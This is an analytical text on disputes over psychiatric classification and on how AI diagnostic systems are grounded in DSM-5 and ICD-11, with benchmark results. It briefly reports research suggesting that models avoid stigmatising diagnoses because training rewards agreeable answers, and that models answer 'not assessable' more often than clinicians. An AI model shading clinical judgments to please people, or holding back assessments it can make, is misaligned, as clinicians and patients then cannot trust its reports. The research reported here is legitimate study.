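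A category's usefulness has to be tested separately from whether it contains a value judgement. Criterion B may depend on norms about work and self-care, but a diagnosis that includes it could still help a clinician predict how a patient will do or which treatment will work. A category such as "people born on a Tuesday" would be useless to the clinician even though it contains no value judgement.

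## Disputed diagnoses and what the disputes were about

In six well-known disputes over psychiatric diagnoses since 1970, people disagreed about four things:

- whether a category should exist at all
- where its boundary lies, either with normal life or with a neighbouring category
- what consequences a decision would have
- which aims a classification should serve when it cannot serve them all

Most of the disputes involved more than one of these, and evidence helps with some much more than others.

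### Whether a category should exist: homosexuality

DSM-I (1952) listed homosexuality as a "sociopathic personality disturbance" and DSM-II (1968) as a "sexual deviation". *Out of DSM* (Drescher, 2015) traces these classifications to psychoanalysts who believed that heterosexuality was the only biological norm and that bad parenting caused homosexuality. They drew their conclusions from patients who sought treatment, and some other theorists studied prisoners.

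Researchers who studied people outside clinics and prisons got different results. Alfred Kinsey surveyed thousands of people and found that homosexuality was much more common than psychiatrists thought. In the late 1950s the psychologist Evelyn Hooker compared the psychological test results of 30 gay men and 30 heterosexual men, none of them psychiatric patients, and found no more signs of disturbance in the gay men. A common condition can still be a disorder, so Hooker's study is more relevant than Kinsey's survey, even though it was small. It contradicted the belief that all gay men were severely disturbed.

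Most American psychiatrists ignored this research until gay activists disrupted the APA's annual meetings in 1970 and 1971. The activists then spoke on panels, and in 1972 the psychiatrist John Fryer joined them in disguise, as "Dr. H Anonymous", to describe the discrimination that gay psychiatrists faced in their profession.

Robert Spitzer, who later led the work on DSM-III, wrote the case for removing the diagnosis, which appears in the American Psychiatric Association's *Homosexuality and Sexual Orientation Disturbance* (1973). The main argument is short:

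1. A psychiatric disorder must either regularly cause distress or regularly go with a general impairment in social functioning.
2. Many homosexual people are satisfied with their orientation and function well.
3. So homosexuality by itself is not a psychiatric disorder.

The second premise is factual, and Hooker's study supports it. The first is a proposal about what should count as a disorder. Opponents could accept all of Hooker's data and still argue that failing to function heterosexually was itself the impairment. Spitzer answered that if falling short of what society considers optimal were enough to make something a disorder, the manual would also have to list celibacy, vegetarianism, religious fanaticism and racism. He was careful not to say that homosexuality was normal or as valuable as heterosexuality, so a psychiatrist who disapproved of it could still vote for the change. In a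 later article, *The diagnostic status of homosexuality in DSM-III*, he concluded that the issue was a value judgement about heterosexuality, not a factual dispute about homosexuality.

The APA's trustees voted to remove the diagnosis of homosexuality in December 1973. Thirteen voted for the change, two abstained and four were absent, according to Time's *The Sexes*. Psychoanalysts who opposed the decision then petitioned for a vote of all members. The APA Foundation's *APA Official Ballot for Amendments Referendum* reports that 5,854 members supported the trustees, 3,810 opposed them and 367 abstained. Supporters made up 58% of those who returned a ballot, but about half of the roughly 20,000 members did not vote. Drescher stresses that members were voting on whether they favored the trustees' decision, not on whether homosexuality was a disorder. The distinction seems to matter little,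 since a majority against the trustees would have rejected the removal.

The decision was also a compromise. The APA replaced homosexuality with "sexual orientation disturbance", a diagnosis for people who were attracted to their own sex and were disturbed by this or wanted to change it. In 1980, DSM-III replaced that with "ego-dystonic homosexuality", meaning homosexuality that the person does not want. Critics asked whether short people who were unhappy about their height had a mental disorder too, and the APA dropped the category in 1987. *Proposed declassification of disease categories related to sexual orientation* recounts that the WHO nevertheless put a similar category in ICD-10, which it approved in 1990. ICD-11 no longer includes it.

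Evidence settled some of the factual questions, but no study could have established Spitzer's first premise. In 1973 Spitzer claimed that modern treatment enabled a significant proportion of homosexual people who wanted to change their orientation to do so. Drescher writes that nobody ever meaningfully verified the psychoanalysts' claims of cures.

### Where a boundary lies: grief and autism

The dispute over bereavement was about who has major depression, and both sides accepted that the disorder exists. Under DSM-IV, a clinician would not usually diagnose it in someone who had recently lost a loved one. The exceptions were symptoms that lasted more than two months or included marked impairment, suicidal thoughts, psychosis, slowed movement or a morbid preoccupation with worthlessness. The DSM-5 task force removed this "bereavement exclusion" in 2013. Sabin and Daniels (2017), in *Seeking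 Legitimacy for DSM-5*, give three main reasons:

- Depression after a bereavement looks clinically similar to other depression.
- It seemed arbitrary to exempt grief and not, for example, the effects of divorce or losing a job.
- A missed diagnosis could end in suicide.

According to *Grief, depression, and the DSM-5*, every side agreed that DSM-IV was inconsistent in exempting only bereavement from the diagnosis of major depression. DSM-5 removed the exemption, but the task force could also have made the manual consistent by extending it to reactions to other losses.

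Whether depression after bereavement resembles other depression is a factual question, and the evidence is mixed. Pies (2014), who defends removing the bereavement exclusion, acknowledges that population surveys seemed to show a lower risk of recurrence after some bereavement-related depression. But the surveys did not match the groups for severity, duration or impairment, so something other than bereavement could explain the difference. Pies gives more weight to a study that followed young people for about five years. It compared 42 who became depressed within two months of a parent's death, 30 who became depressed at least a year after the death, and 30 depressed young people who had not been bereaved. The groups were similar in severity, impairment, duration and risk of recurrence. But with groups this small, the study could easily have missed a real difference, and it provides little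 evidence about widows and widowers.

*The Bereavement Exclusion Debate in the DSM-5* notes that people also disagreed about which studies were relevant. A low risk of recurrence might suggest that an episode was normal grief, but Pies replies that an episode can be a disorder even if it never recurs.

Sabin and Daniels argue that the central disagreement was about values. They think the two sides would have treated patients in much the same way, reassuring those with normal grief and offering therapy or medication to those with depression. The two sides disagreed about how to weigh the risk of missing depression against the risk of medicalizing grief, which Sabin and Daniels call a matter of ethics and policy.

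This seems only partly right. Kendler, who favored removing the bereavement exclusion, expected clinicians to intervene only when experience and good evidence indicated that treatment was needed. Allen Frances, who had chaired the DSM-IV task force, expected many grieving people to get unnecessary and possibly harmful drugs. They disagreed partly about what doctors would do, which researchers could test with prescription records. Someone who thinks a missed depression is far worse than a needless prescription could still side with Frances if they expected enough needless prescriptions.

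Pies tries to ease this worry by citing a large American survey in which the exclusion would have ruled out a diagnosis of depression for only 0.5% of people. But that also means the change could help only a small share of people.

DSM-5 and ICD-11 still treat bereavement differently despite the evidence. ICD-11 allows clinicians to diagnose depression in a bereaved person but raises the threshold. Symptoms should have lasted at least a month and include something unlikely in normal grief, such as suicidal thoughts or extreme guilt unrelated to the person who died. So a widow with five symptoms three weeks after her husband's death might be diagnosed with major depression under DSM-5 but with no depressive disorder under ICD-11.

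The dispute over Asperger's syndrome was about a boundary between diagnoses. The syndrome was a form of autism without the delays in language and intellectual development that often accompany it. In 2013 DSM-5 merged it with autistic disorder and several related diagnoses into a single autism spectrum disorder, and ICD-11 later did much the same. *Mental, behavioral and neurodevelopmental disorders in the ICD-11* (Stein, Szatmari et al., 2020) reports that several systematic reviews had found the distinctions between the older diagnoses to be of doubtful validity or matters of degree.

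Evidence probably played a larger part in this dispute than in the other five, because researchers could compare the groups without first deciding whether autism is a disorder. The evidence was not quite decisive, since a difference of degree can still be worth naming, as with hurricanes and tropical storms. Both manuals now ask clinicians to record a patient's language and intellectual level alongside the diagnosis, and Stein and colleagues report little or no research on whether these additions are useful or the right ones.

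The public argument was largely about services. As Wang recounts, a diagnosis of autism or Asperger's in the United States could entitle someone to costly services such as one-on-one therapy. Several studies predicted that many people with Asperger's would not meet the stricter new criteria. After autism groups pressured the committee, it added a proviso that people who already had one of the old diagnoses would get the new one.

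Two people with identical traits could both fall just short of the new criteria. If one was diagnosed with Asperger's in 2012, the proviso gives that person a diagnosis of autism spectrum disorder. If the other first saw a psychiatrist in 2014, that person gets no autism diagnosis. No fact about autism explains the difference. The proviso makes sense as a way to stop people from losing help they relied on, which is a reasonable aim but has nothing to do with how many kinds of autism there are.

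### What the consequences will be: gaming disorder

DSM-5 put "internet gaming disorder" in a section for conditions that need more study. The workgroup had examined more than 250 publications and thought there was good evidence of harm, but not enough evidence to confirm a mental disorder. The WHO, however, proposed a gaming disorder diagnosis in 2016 and included it in the version of ICD-11 released in 2018, which the World Health Assembly approved in May 2019, according to Kestel and Reed (2024). The diagnosis requires that a person has lost control over gaming, puts it ahead of other interests and daily activities, and continues despite bad consequences. The pattern must also cause significant impairment.

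A group of scholars published an open letter against the proposal in 2017, and many clinicians wrote replies. The critics objected partly to the quality of the research. Wang examines their other objections, which were about what the diagnosis would do to people, and finds that the two sides made opposite predictions:

| Question | Critics of the diagnosis | Supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Would it worsen moral panic about games? | Yes, because official recognition usually feeds a panic | No, because the public would get clear information about which gaming is harmful |
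| Would it harm healthy gamers? | Yes, through false positives, stigma and forced treatment of children | Rarely, because the diagnosis requires significant impairment |
| Do patients need it to get treatment? | No, people see family therapists without having a "family disorder" | Often, because many insurers and health systems will not pay without a diagnosis |

Wang concludes that much of the disagreement was factual. Both sides seemed to think it would be bad to stigmatize healthy gamers or to leave people with serious problems untreated, but they disagreed about which would happen, and neither had much evidence. One group of supporters complained that the critics kept writing "might" and "may", but Wang points out that the supporters' own predictions were just as speculative. Professional background may also have influenced what people expected. Most supporters came from clinical work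 and public health, while critics tended to come from fields such as media psychology and games research.

Disputes about diagnoses need not come down to values. Shadloo and colleagues, for example, argued that medicalizing a behavior can reduce stigma in some countries, because the alternative is to involve the police and courts. Researchers could check that claim, and could also compare stigma and access to treatment in countries before and after they adopt ICD-11. Wang mentions some promising research on the stigma of behavioral addictions, but finds no evidence that the WHO's decision resolved the earlier disagreements.

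As with a diagnostic threshold, though, the facts alone would not settle the trade-off. If a study showed that recognizing the disorder got 1,000 people into effective treatment and stigmatized 20,000 healthy gamers, both sides could accept those numbers and still reach opposite conclusions. Wang acknowledges that it is unclear how much the experts would disagree about how bad the consequences are. Wang also acknowledges that experts did disagree in this way about smoking, with some considering stigma useful because it discouraged people from smoking. The argument for doing the research first is that it would show how much disagreement remains once the facts are known.

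### Which aims a classification should serve

The dispute over gaming disorder was partly about the aims of the ICD. Supporters of the diagnosis said that the ICD exists for clinicians and patients, so their needs should come first. Critics saw no reason for those needs to always outweigh the interests of healthy people whom the diagnosis might affect. Wang considers this a genuine disagreement about values and the second main source of controversy over psychiatric classification.

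There was a similar debate over attenuated psychosis syndrome, a proposed diagnosis for people with mild psychotic symptoms, such as hearing voices they suspect are not real, who might later develop a full psychotic disorder. In *Values and DSM-5*, Gonçalves, Dantas and Banzato (2016) reviewed the arguments over including it in DSM-5 and scored how much each group stressed particular values. Part of their table is below, where more plus signs mean more emphasis. NAMI is the National Alliance on Mental Illness, an American advocacy group, and "Frances" stands for critics from outside the DSM-5 process.

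| Value or concern | DSM-5 workgroup | NAMI | Frances | DSM-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relieving suffering and preventing psychosis | +++ | +++ | + | + |
| Expanding research | ++ | – | – | + |
| Stigma and inappropriate antipsychotic drugs | ++ | +++ | +++ | – |
| Commercial and political influence | – | ++ | +++ | – |

The workgroup and Frances disagreed even though both stressed stigma and inappropriate drugs. The workgroup also valued the research that a new category would make possible, and Frances worried much more about commercial influence. NAMI scored highest on both preventing psychosis and avoiding stigma, but the table cannot show how it would weigh one against the other. The scores in *Values and DSM-5* are three psychiatrists' judgements of what other people emphasized, so someone who said little about a value may still have thought it important.

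The factual question was how many people with the syndrome would develop psychosis. *A Clinical Perspective on Multidimensional Assessment of Clinical High-Risk States for Psychosis* cites an analysis of 27 studies and 2,502 patients at high risk, in which about 22% had developed psychosis after one year and 36% after three. Nearly two thirds had not become psychotic after three years, though many of them still had mild symptoms, depression or anxiety.

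Whether 36% is high enough depends on how one weighs missed cases against needless diagnoses. If the label's only purpose were to catch future psychosis, the cut-off formula for a single patient would favor diagnosing a typical member of this group only if a missed case were at least 1.8 times as bad as a needless diagnosis (0.64 / 0.36). With the one-year figure, it would have to be about 3.5 times as bad.

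This calculation assumes that early detection does some good. *What is a mental disorder?* compares the syndrome with high cholesterol, which also matters mainly as a risk factor. Doctors lowered the threshold for diagnosing high cholesterol when statins became available, and again when the drugs became cheap. For attenuated psychosis, the paper finds too little data on whether treatment is safe, effective and worth the cost, and notes that psychosis carries far more stigma than heart disease. *Discriminative validity of Clinical High-Risk Status for Psychosis among help-seekers* adds that researchers have neglected the important comparison between people who meet the high-risk criteria and other help-seekers who do not.

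DSM-5 put the syndrome in its section for further study as a compromise, and DSM-5-TR left it there in 2022. This gave researchers shared criteria without making the syndrome an established diagnosis for clinicians. The compromise was probably sensible, given how little anyone knew about treatment.

One classification cannot always serve both researchers and clinicians. During the work on DSM-5, researchers wanted to describe personality disorders as positions on a spectrum, while clinicians found this confusing and worried about reimbursement. In 2012 an APA assembly made up mostly of clinicians voted to move all such scales to the appendix. Wang proposes having several classifications, each for its own purpose, as the US National Institute of Mental Health tried to do with a separate framework for neuroscience research. An insurer would still need to pick one, and one objection is that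 experts would argue about which to use. Wang accepts that having several classifications would resolve only some disagreements.

The WHO and the APA had different options for classifying gender incongruence. The APA listed gender identity disorder in earlier editions of the DSM and renamed it "gender dysphoria" in DSM-5, as *Using the Generic Model of Psychotherapy to Develop a Culturally-Sensitive Approach* recounts. The DSM-5 diagnosis requires distress or impairment as well as a mismatch between a person's experienced gender and the one assigned at birth. In ICD-11, the WHO moved the condition from the chapter on mental disorders to a new chapter on conditions related to sexual health, where it is called "gender incongruence" and does not require distress.

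The WHO wanted to reduce stigma without removing the code that many people need to get medical care. The APA's manual covers only mental disorders, so the APA could not move the diagnosis to another chapter. It could only keep the diagnosis or delete it, and if it had deleted it, some patients might have lost their insurance coverage. The two manuals could therefore have classified the condition differently even if their committees had agreed on all the facts about it and on all the values involved.

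People do disagree, though, about whether a diagnosis should require distress. Requiring it follows Spitzer's 1973 test and spares contented people a psychiatric diagnosis, but it may leave them without a diagnostic code when they want treatment. The source of the distress also matters. *Sexual orientation and gender identity* attributes the higher rates of distress among lesbian, gay and bisexual people to their minority status and to discrimination. If the same is true of much of the distress that transgender people report, a diagnosis that requires distress could partly measure how other people treat them. Researchers can investigate that, as well as whether moving the category reduces stigma. Whether a classification of diseases should include a condition that needs medical care but causes no distress depends on what the classification is for.

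### Did politics corrupt the manual or correct it?

People often say that social prejudice corrupted the manual by putting homosexuality in it, and that activists corrected the manual by getting the diagnosis removed. Opponents of the 1973 decision argued that the removal was the political corruption. Charles Socarides, the psychoanalyst who circulated the petition for a members' vote, told Time that the ruling was "the medical hoax of the century". Both sides can point to political pressure, so we can't tell from the pressure alone which change was the mistake.

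Zachar and Kendler (2012), in *The removal of Pluto from the class of planets and homosexuality*, compare the removal of homosexuality from the list of psychiatric disorders with the 2006 vote by astronomers that Pluto was not a planet. There too, a committee had failed to agree, the wording changed at the last minute, and the losers circulated a petition. They complained that only a few hundred of the International Astronomical Union's 9,000 members were still at the meeting when it voted. Political maneuvering is therefore not peculiar to psychiatry, and Zachar and Kendler think some of it is normal when a profession has to adopt one official classification and the evidence does not settle which. The stakes were very different, however, because being gay is a different experience in a society that considers it an illness, while Pluto is unaffected by what astronomers call it.

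A defender of value-free classification can say that a change is a correction if the evidence would have justified it without any pressure. On this view, the protests led the APA to act in 1973 by getting psychiatrists to look at research they had been ignoring, and studies like Hooker's justified the decision. The standard also gives sensible results for Asperger's syndrome. It supports merging the diagnosis into autism spectrum disorder, for which there was evidence, but not the rule that protected existing diagnoses.

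Evidence counts for or against a disorder only once people have agreed on what a disorder is. Socarides argued that evolution had programmed males and females to mate with the opposite sex. This is close to Boorse's view of function, although Boorse would not call every disease an illness. A defender of the 1973 decision might reply that nobody has shown a failure of any biological mechanism in gay people. But if biologists did find such a failure, most people who call the decision a correction would presumably still not want the diagnosis back, which suggests that their reasons were never only about biology.

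People who think values belong in the classification can say that the psychiatrists of 1952 used bad ones. They treated society's disapproval of a group as if it were a harm that the group suffered from within. The test is then whether a committee can justify its reasons to everyone affected, including the people it diagnoses. Sabin and Daniels turn this into a procedure with three conditions:

- The committee publishes its reasons.
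- Fair-minded people would accept the reasons as relevant.
- People can challenge the decision, and the committee revises it when new evidence or arguments appear.

They think the DSM-5 process met the first condition in the bereavement case but not the second, because it answered a worry about overtreatment with research on how similar two kinds of depression are. They would have brought in bereaved families, grief counselors and clergy. They suggest the APA could then have dropped the exclusion, checked the effects over two years, and restored the exclusion if the critics turned out to be right. This suggestion is especially good because it would have tested the predictions on which Kendler and Frances disagreed.

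A fair procedure can still give the wrong answer. If 1,023 of the members who supported the trustees in 1974 had voted the other way, the same procedure would have produced a vote against removing the diagnosis. Zachar and Kendler want a fair way of choosing experts, but they also say that homosexuality never should have been labeled a disorder, and no vote could establish that. Choosing the experts is also hard, because many of the psychiatrists who knew most about homosexuality in 1973 had a professional interest in keeping the diagnosis.

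Both sides can apply Spitzer's test of whether a committee would accept the same reasoning about a condition that nobody was campaigning over. A nineteenth-century physician who diagnosed "drapetomania" in enslaved people who ran away would hardly have diagnosed it in a free worker who left a cruel employer. Psychiatrists who counted contented gay people as ill did not say the same of contented celibates. The test also counts against Spitzer's own compromise, since the manual had no diagnosis for people distressed about their height.

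Consistency is less helpful in deciding whether grief should rule out a diagnosis of depression. DSM-IV was inconsistent because it exempted people whose spouse had died but not people who had divorced. Exempting both groups or neither would have been consistent, so consistency alone can't determine which DSM-5 should have done.

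## How AI outputs are tied to a classification

An AI system's diagnosis is grounded in a manual only if some procedure uses the manual to produce or reject the diagnosis. A chatbot that adds "according to DSM-5" to its answer may have produced the phrase from memory without consulting the manual.

A classification can constrain a model at five points:

| Point | When it acts | What the classification supplies |
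|---|---|---|
| Training labels | Before anyone uses the system | The diagnoses that the model learns to predict |
| Retrieved passages | Just before the model answers | Text that software adds to the prompt |
| Rules or a knowledge graph | While the system reaches or checks a diagnosis | Conditions that the diagnosis must meet |
| Closed list | When the model gives its answer | The only answers allowed |
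| Answer key | During testing | The answers that earn credit |

Strictly speaking, only retrieved passages, rules and closed lists ground the output of a system in use. Training labels and answer keys influence which system the developers end up with.

An invented patient can show what happens to the rule for major depression at each point. A man has had low mood, insomnia, fatigue and poor concentration for three weeks, since he lost his job. He has four of the nine DSM symptoms, including a core one, but the diagnosis requires five. A psychiatrist might diagnose an adjustment disorder (a troubled reaction to a stressful event) or "other specified depressive disorder". They might also judge his symptoms severe enough to count as major depression anyway, or diagnose nothing and see him again in two weeks.

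### Training labels

Developers often train a diagnostic model on cases that somebody has already labeled. For example, *Toward Zero-Egress Psychiatric AI* (2026) describes a system that runs on the user's device and uses language models trained to recognize five diagnostic categories aligned with DSM-5, including major depressive disorder. The model in *MDD-thinker* was trained to diagnose only that disorder and was about 83% accurate on its test data.

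If the only labels are "major depressive disorder" and "no major depressive disorder", and they follow the DSM rule, the unemployed man gets the same label as somebody with no symptoms. The model may still learn from the case descriptions that he resembles people just above the threshold, but training rewards it for giving him a different label from theirs. The labels also don't distinguish a patient who became depressed after a loss from one who became depressed for no apparent reason. A language model trained this way can still write about such differences, but the training doesn't reward it for including them in a diagnosis.

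### Retrieved passages

In retrieval-augmented generation, software looks up relevant passages and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. Cremaschi, Ditolve and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding the mind*, built a system of this kind on ICD-11, the standard manual in Italy, where they work. It operates as follows:

1. The developers collected 719 entries from ICD-11's chapter on mental disorders and added the WHO's more detailed diagnostic guidance.
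2. Software converted each entry into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. When a clinician enters a case description, software converts that into a vector too and finds the four closest entries.
4. The language model Gemma 2, which has 27 billion parameters, receives the description and the four entries and writes a diagnosis.

The developers tested the system on 104 teaching cases from a DSM-5-TR casebook. Four psychologists and psychotherapists compared its answers with the book's and scored each from 0 to 1, with an average of 0.761. The paper calls this an accuracy of 76%, but a wrong diagnosis from a similar group of disorders could earn about 0.5, so it is not the share of cases the system got right. On a stricter count of whether the system's main diagnosis matched the text of the book's, it scored 0.524. Four smaller models using the same database scored between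 0.165 and 0.272 on the strict count, so retrieval evidently does not make up for a weak model.

The search compares meanings and does not count symptoms, so a description of the unemployed man would probably bring up the entry for depression even though he is below the threshold. It also returns four entries for any input, even a description of a healthy person. The model could still answer that no disorder is present, but none of the retrieved text would suggest that answer.

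The system's answers also depend on what the developers leave out of the database. Cremaschi and colleagues removed the codes for relationship problems and maltreatment, which ICD-11 lists outside the chapter on mental disorders. The system therefore has no passage to support the answer that a patient's low mood is mainly the result of living with a violent partner.

Retrieval constrains the model only loosely, because the model can depart from the retrieved passages. In the paper's main example, the system diagnosed a 33-year-old woman with "Borderline Personality Disorder (6D10)", a diagnosis the paper counts as correct. The matching database entry, however, is "Borderline pattern" (6D11.5), which in ICD-11 is an optional addition to a diagnosis of personality disorder. The answer also listed substance use among her symptoms, although the case description mentions only overdoses.

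### Rules and knowledge graphs

Rules can constrain a diagnosis much more tightly. Developers can have a language model turn ICD-11's written criteria into a logic program, which an expert then reviews and corrects. A rule engine, not the language model, applies the finished program to the patient's data, so the same data always give the same result.

*MENTALBENCH* (2026) stores DSM-5's criteria for 23 disorders in a knowledge graph, which a psychiatrist checked with advice from a clinical psychologist. The graph also has 87 nodes with rules for telling similar disorders apart. Its entry for a depressive episode comes down to four conditions:

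- minimum number of symptoms: 5
- core symptoms: at least one
- minimum duration: 2 weeks
- functional impairment: true

A program that applied these conditions literally would find that the unemployed man does not have major depression, however bad his four symptoms were. The conditions do not allow for the DSM's exception for symptoms that are persistent and severe. They also reduce impairment, which the DSM treats as a difficult clinical judgement, to a true-or-false field.

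Another node in the graph assigns depressive symptoms that follow a stressful event but don't meet the full criteria to adjustment disorder. The man would probably get that diagnosis instead. It is a reasonable diagnosis that many psychiatrists would make, but the program cannot output that he is a borderline case.

### Closed lists

A developer can also limit a model to a fixed set of answers. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MentalSeek-Dx*, did this in a test called MentalDx Bench, made from 712 anonymized psychiatric records. Twelve psychiatrists labeled the records by ICD-11, using 76 disorders in 16 broad categories. Each of 18 models then received the records and a list of permitted categories and disorders. Software counted an answer as correct only if it matched the label exactly. Five of the models scored as follows:

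| Model | Correct category | Correct disorder |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 83.15% | 52.67% |
| GPT-5.1 | 81.18% | 54.49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.76% | 59.69% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.37% | 55.20% |
| ClinicalGPT-R1 | 36.10% | 10.53% |

Of the 18 models, Qwen3-Max had the best category score and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best disorder score. Disorder scores are bound to be somewhat lower than category scores, since it is harder to pick one of 76 disorders than one of 16 categories. But the models did especially badly on some common conditions. None scored above 46% on the records of mood disorders, the category that includes depression.

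Psychiatrists reviewed 360 of the wrong answers and attributed most to faulty inference, failure to identify the condition or overlooked symptoms. About 7% were typos, which count as errors because the software requires an exact match. Sun and colleagues conclude that the models link symptom keywords to disease names, whereas a psychiatrist forms several hypotheses and rules them out.

Before the test, the researchers removed records with incomplete assessments, ambiguous conclusions or more than one disorder. This made answers easier to score, but it also removed many of the patients about whom psychiatrists disagree. The test allows only one disorder as an answer, which rules out answering that a patient has two disorders or none, or that it is too early to tell. For example, a model could not leave the unemployed man undiagnosed and suggest another appointment in two weeks.

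A prompt can rule out answers less visibly. In *Simulated Reasoning and Self-Verification for Psychiatric Diagnosis in Generalist Large Language Models*, Sarma (2026) gave four models 106 cases from the DSM-5-TR casebook and told them that each patient had "one or more" diagnoses. The book gives no diagnosis for one of the cases, but every model made at least one. In a second round, the models compared their diagnoses in pairs and dropped any that another explained better. The procedure stopped when one diagnosis was left, so it could never end with none.

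Models sometimes decline to give a rating when the format allows it. In *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment*, ten models rated 100 items from transcripts of three simulated interviews and could answer "not assessable". Even on items that can be assessed from a transcript alone, the models gave that answer 19.4% of the time, compared with 11.4% for early-career clinicians who had watched the recordings.

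### Answer keys

An answer key determines which answers receive credit, though a model can still give any answer. Developers who want a better score therefore have a reason to train the model to match the key.

*MENTALBENCH* uses its knowledge graph to generate a test of 24,750 synthetic cases. Software selects symptoms and other facts from the graph, language models write them up as a patient's story or a clinical summary, and each case comes with four possible diagnoses. There are four types of case. The table gives the scores of the best model overall, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and of a small open-weight model, Qwen 3 8B:

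| Type of case | Cases | Correct answer | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete clinical summary | 1,725 | One diagnosis | 94.3% | 89.7% |
| Patient's own incomplete account | 3,450 | One diagnosis | 91.2% | 77.8% |
| Evidence fits two disorders | 6,525 | Both diagnoses | 15.0% | 55.4% |
| Further evidence rules one of them out | 13,050 | One diagnosis | 74.8% | 2.5% |
| All cases | 24,750 | | 62.7% | 33.1% |

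Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen 3 8B both did well when they only had to recognize a disorder. When two disorders fitted the evidence, Claude usually failed to give both. Qwen gave both more often, but it almost never narrowed its answer to one when the evidence allowed. Other commercial and open-weight models mostly differed in the same way. When the prompt told models to choose only one answer, they did well on cases where the evidence allowed a single diagnosis, so much of the difficulty lay in deciding how many diagnoses to give. The models in both benchmarks date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

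One of the published test cases resembles the unemployed man's. For five months the patient has had depressed mood, agitation or slowness, feelings of worthlessness or guilt, and thoughts of death or suicide. Major depressive disorder is marked as the correct answer, although the graph requires five symptoms and the patient has four. The other options are bipolar I disorder and two types of schizoaffective disorder.

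The developers deliberately left symptoms out of such cases because patients rarely mention everything, and two experts checked that the intended diagnosis was still reasonable. This is a sensible way to imitate a patient's first account. But a careful clinician who replied that the patient was one symptom short of the diagnosis, and asked about sleep and appetite, would earn no credit for that on the test.

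### Models without a manual

The model would still have diagnostic categories learned from its training text even if a developer left the manual out to avoid these constraints.

In *Patterns vs. Patients*, Drożdż, Dudzic and colleagues (2025) tested 16 general-purpose models on the transcribed life stories of seven Polish people. Three had borderline personality disorder, three had narcissistic personality disorder and one was healthy. The researchers gave each story to each model three times and asked for a diagnosis without listing any options. Only one of the 336 diagnoses, "masochistic personality disorder", named a personality disorder that is not in current diagnostic frameworks.

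The models used the familiar categories unevenly. They recognized borderline personality disorder in 97.9% of attempts at the borderline stories, but more than a quarter of their borderline diagnoses were wrong. They diagnosed narcissistic personality disorder in only 5 of 144 attempts at the narcissistic stories. They diagnosed avoidant personality disorder 54 times, although none of the seven people had it.

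Drożdż and colleagues suggest that models avoid the word "narcissist" because it is stigmatizing and because training rewards agreeable answers. They also note that far more research exists on borderline personality disorder than on other personality disorders, which might explain why models diagnose it so readily. The study did not test either explanation, and seven stories are too few to show how models treat these disorders in general. But it shows that models can use standard diagnostic categories without access to a manual. If a developer leaves the manual out, the model uses a mixture of old and new categories that nobody chose, and clinicians have no text to check it against.

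### Agreement with a manual and truth

The scores above measure agreement with a manual or with someone's interpretation of it. An output conforms to a manual if it matches the result of correctly applying the manual's criteria to the patient, whereas a diagnosis is true if the patient has the condition it names.

The output "this patient meets criteria for major depressive disorder" is true whenever it conforms to the manual. But at least on Kendler's indexical view, a patient can meet every criterion without having the underlying condition, so the output "this patient has major depressive disorder" can conform to the manual and still be false.

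An output can also conform to one manual and not another. A system that followed ICD-11 might correctly report no depressive disorder in the widow who has five symptoms of depression three weeks after her husband's death, but that answer could be wrong according to a DSM-5 answer key. Cremaschi and colleagues built their system on ICD-11 but tested it against DSM-5-TR diagnoses, and they acknowledge that differences between the manuals may have lowered its score.

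An AI output's agreement with a classification is easy to describe as truth. *Leveraging Evidence-Guided LLMs to Enhance Trustworthy Depression Diagnosis* (Yuan, Tamo et al., 2025) describes a method that guides models through DSM-5's criteria step by step and then gives each diagnosis a confidence score. Part of the score is for "factual accuracy", measured by comparing the model's claims with a knowledge graph made from DSM-5. A claim raises the score if the graph supports it and lowers the score if it contradicts the graph, whether or not the claim is right about patients. The rest of the score depends on how closely the reasoning follows DSM-5's rules.

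Their method raised one model's accuracy from 0.31 to 0.76. The answers counted as correct came from another language model, GPT-4o-mini, which had applied DSM-5's criteria to symptoms that experts had marked. The higher score therefore shows closer agreement with the way GPT-4o-mini applied the manual, not necessarily better diagnosis.

*MHGraphBench* (2026) tests models on facts from a biomedical knowledge graph, and it describes its scores as measuring knowledge relative to that graph, not clinical reasoning or safety in general. *MENTALBENCH* likewise warns against treating a good score as evidence that a model is ready for clinical use.

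Agreement with a manual is still worth measuring, because a model that applies a valid category well will usually be right about patients. But the category's validity has to be established separately, because measuring agreement doesn't test it.

### The case for grounding

A grounded diagnosis is easier to trace. If a rule engine rejects major depression, a clinician can see which criterion was not met, such as the number or duration of symptoms, and question it. People can also find mistakes in the reference. For example, *MENTALBENCH* prints an entry on distinguishing major depression from adjustment disorder that gives the key difference as a history of mania. This looks like a copying error from the entry on bipolar disorder. If a model had learned the same mistake from its training text, nobody could have found it by reading. A written reference is also easier to update. When the WHO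 revises ICD-11, the developers of a retrieval system can replace the affected entries without retraining the model.

Grounding can also make diagnoses more consistent. In Drożdż and colleagues' study, six experienced psychiatrists and psychotherapists read the same seven life stories as the models and barely agreed on the diagnoses. Their kappa was 0.11, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The psychiatrists who labeled MentalDx Bench according to ICD-11 had a kappa above 0.8. Shared criteria probably account for some of that difference, but the second group also had full medical records and no ambiguous cases. A system that applies fixed rules would be even more consistent, as long as it extracts the same symptoms from the record each time.

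The benefit with the best evidence is that grounding reduces excessive diagnosis. Sarma, Hanss and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating expert knowledge into large language models improves performance for psychiatric reasoning*, gave three models cases from the DSM-5-TR casebook. The models either diagnosed directly or worked through decision trees that experts had written for separating similar disorders. The best model at direct diagnosis, gpt-4o, changed as follows:

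| | Direct prompt | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the book's diagnoses that the model found | 77.6% | 71.8% |
| Share of the model's diagnoses that were in the book | 43.3% | 65.3% |

If these percentages hold for all the cases combined, then for every 100 diagnoses in the book, the trees removed about 63 false diagnoses and caused the model to miss about 6 more true ones. Someone would prefer the model without the trees only if they thought a missed diagnosis was about 11 times as bad as a false one.

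The trees may matter less for stronger models. In Sarma's later study, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-pro diagnosed without the trees. Of its diagnoses, 76% matched the book's, and it found 82% of the diagnoses in the book. Both figures were higher than gpt-4o's with the trees. Neither study gave the trees to a reasoning model, so it is unclear how much they would help one.

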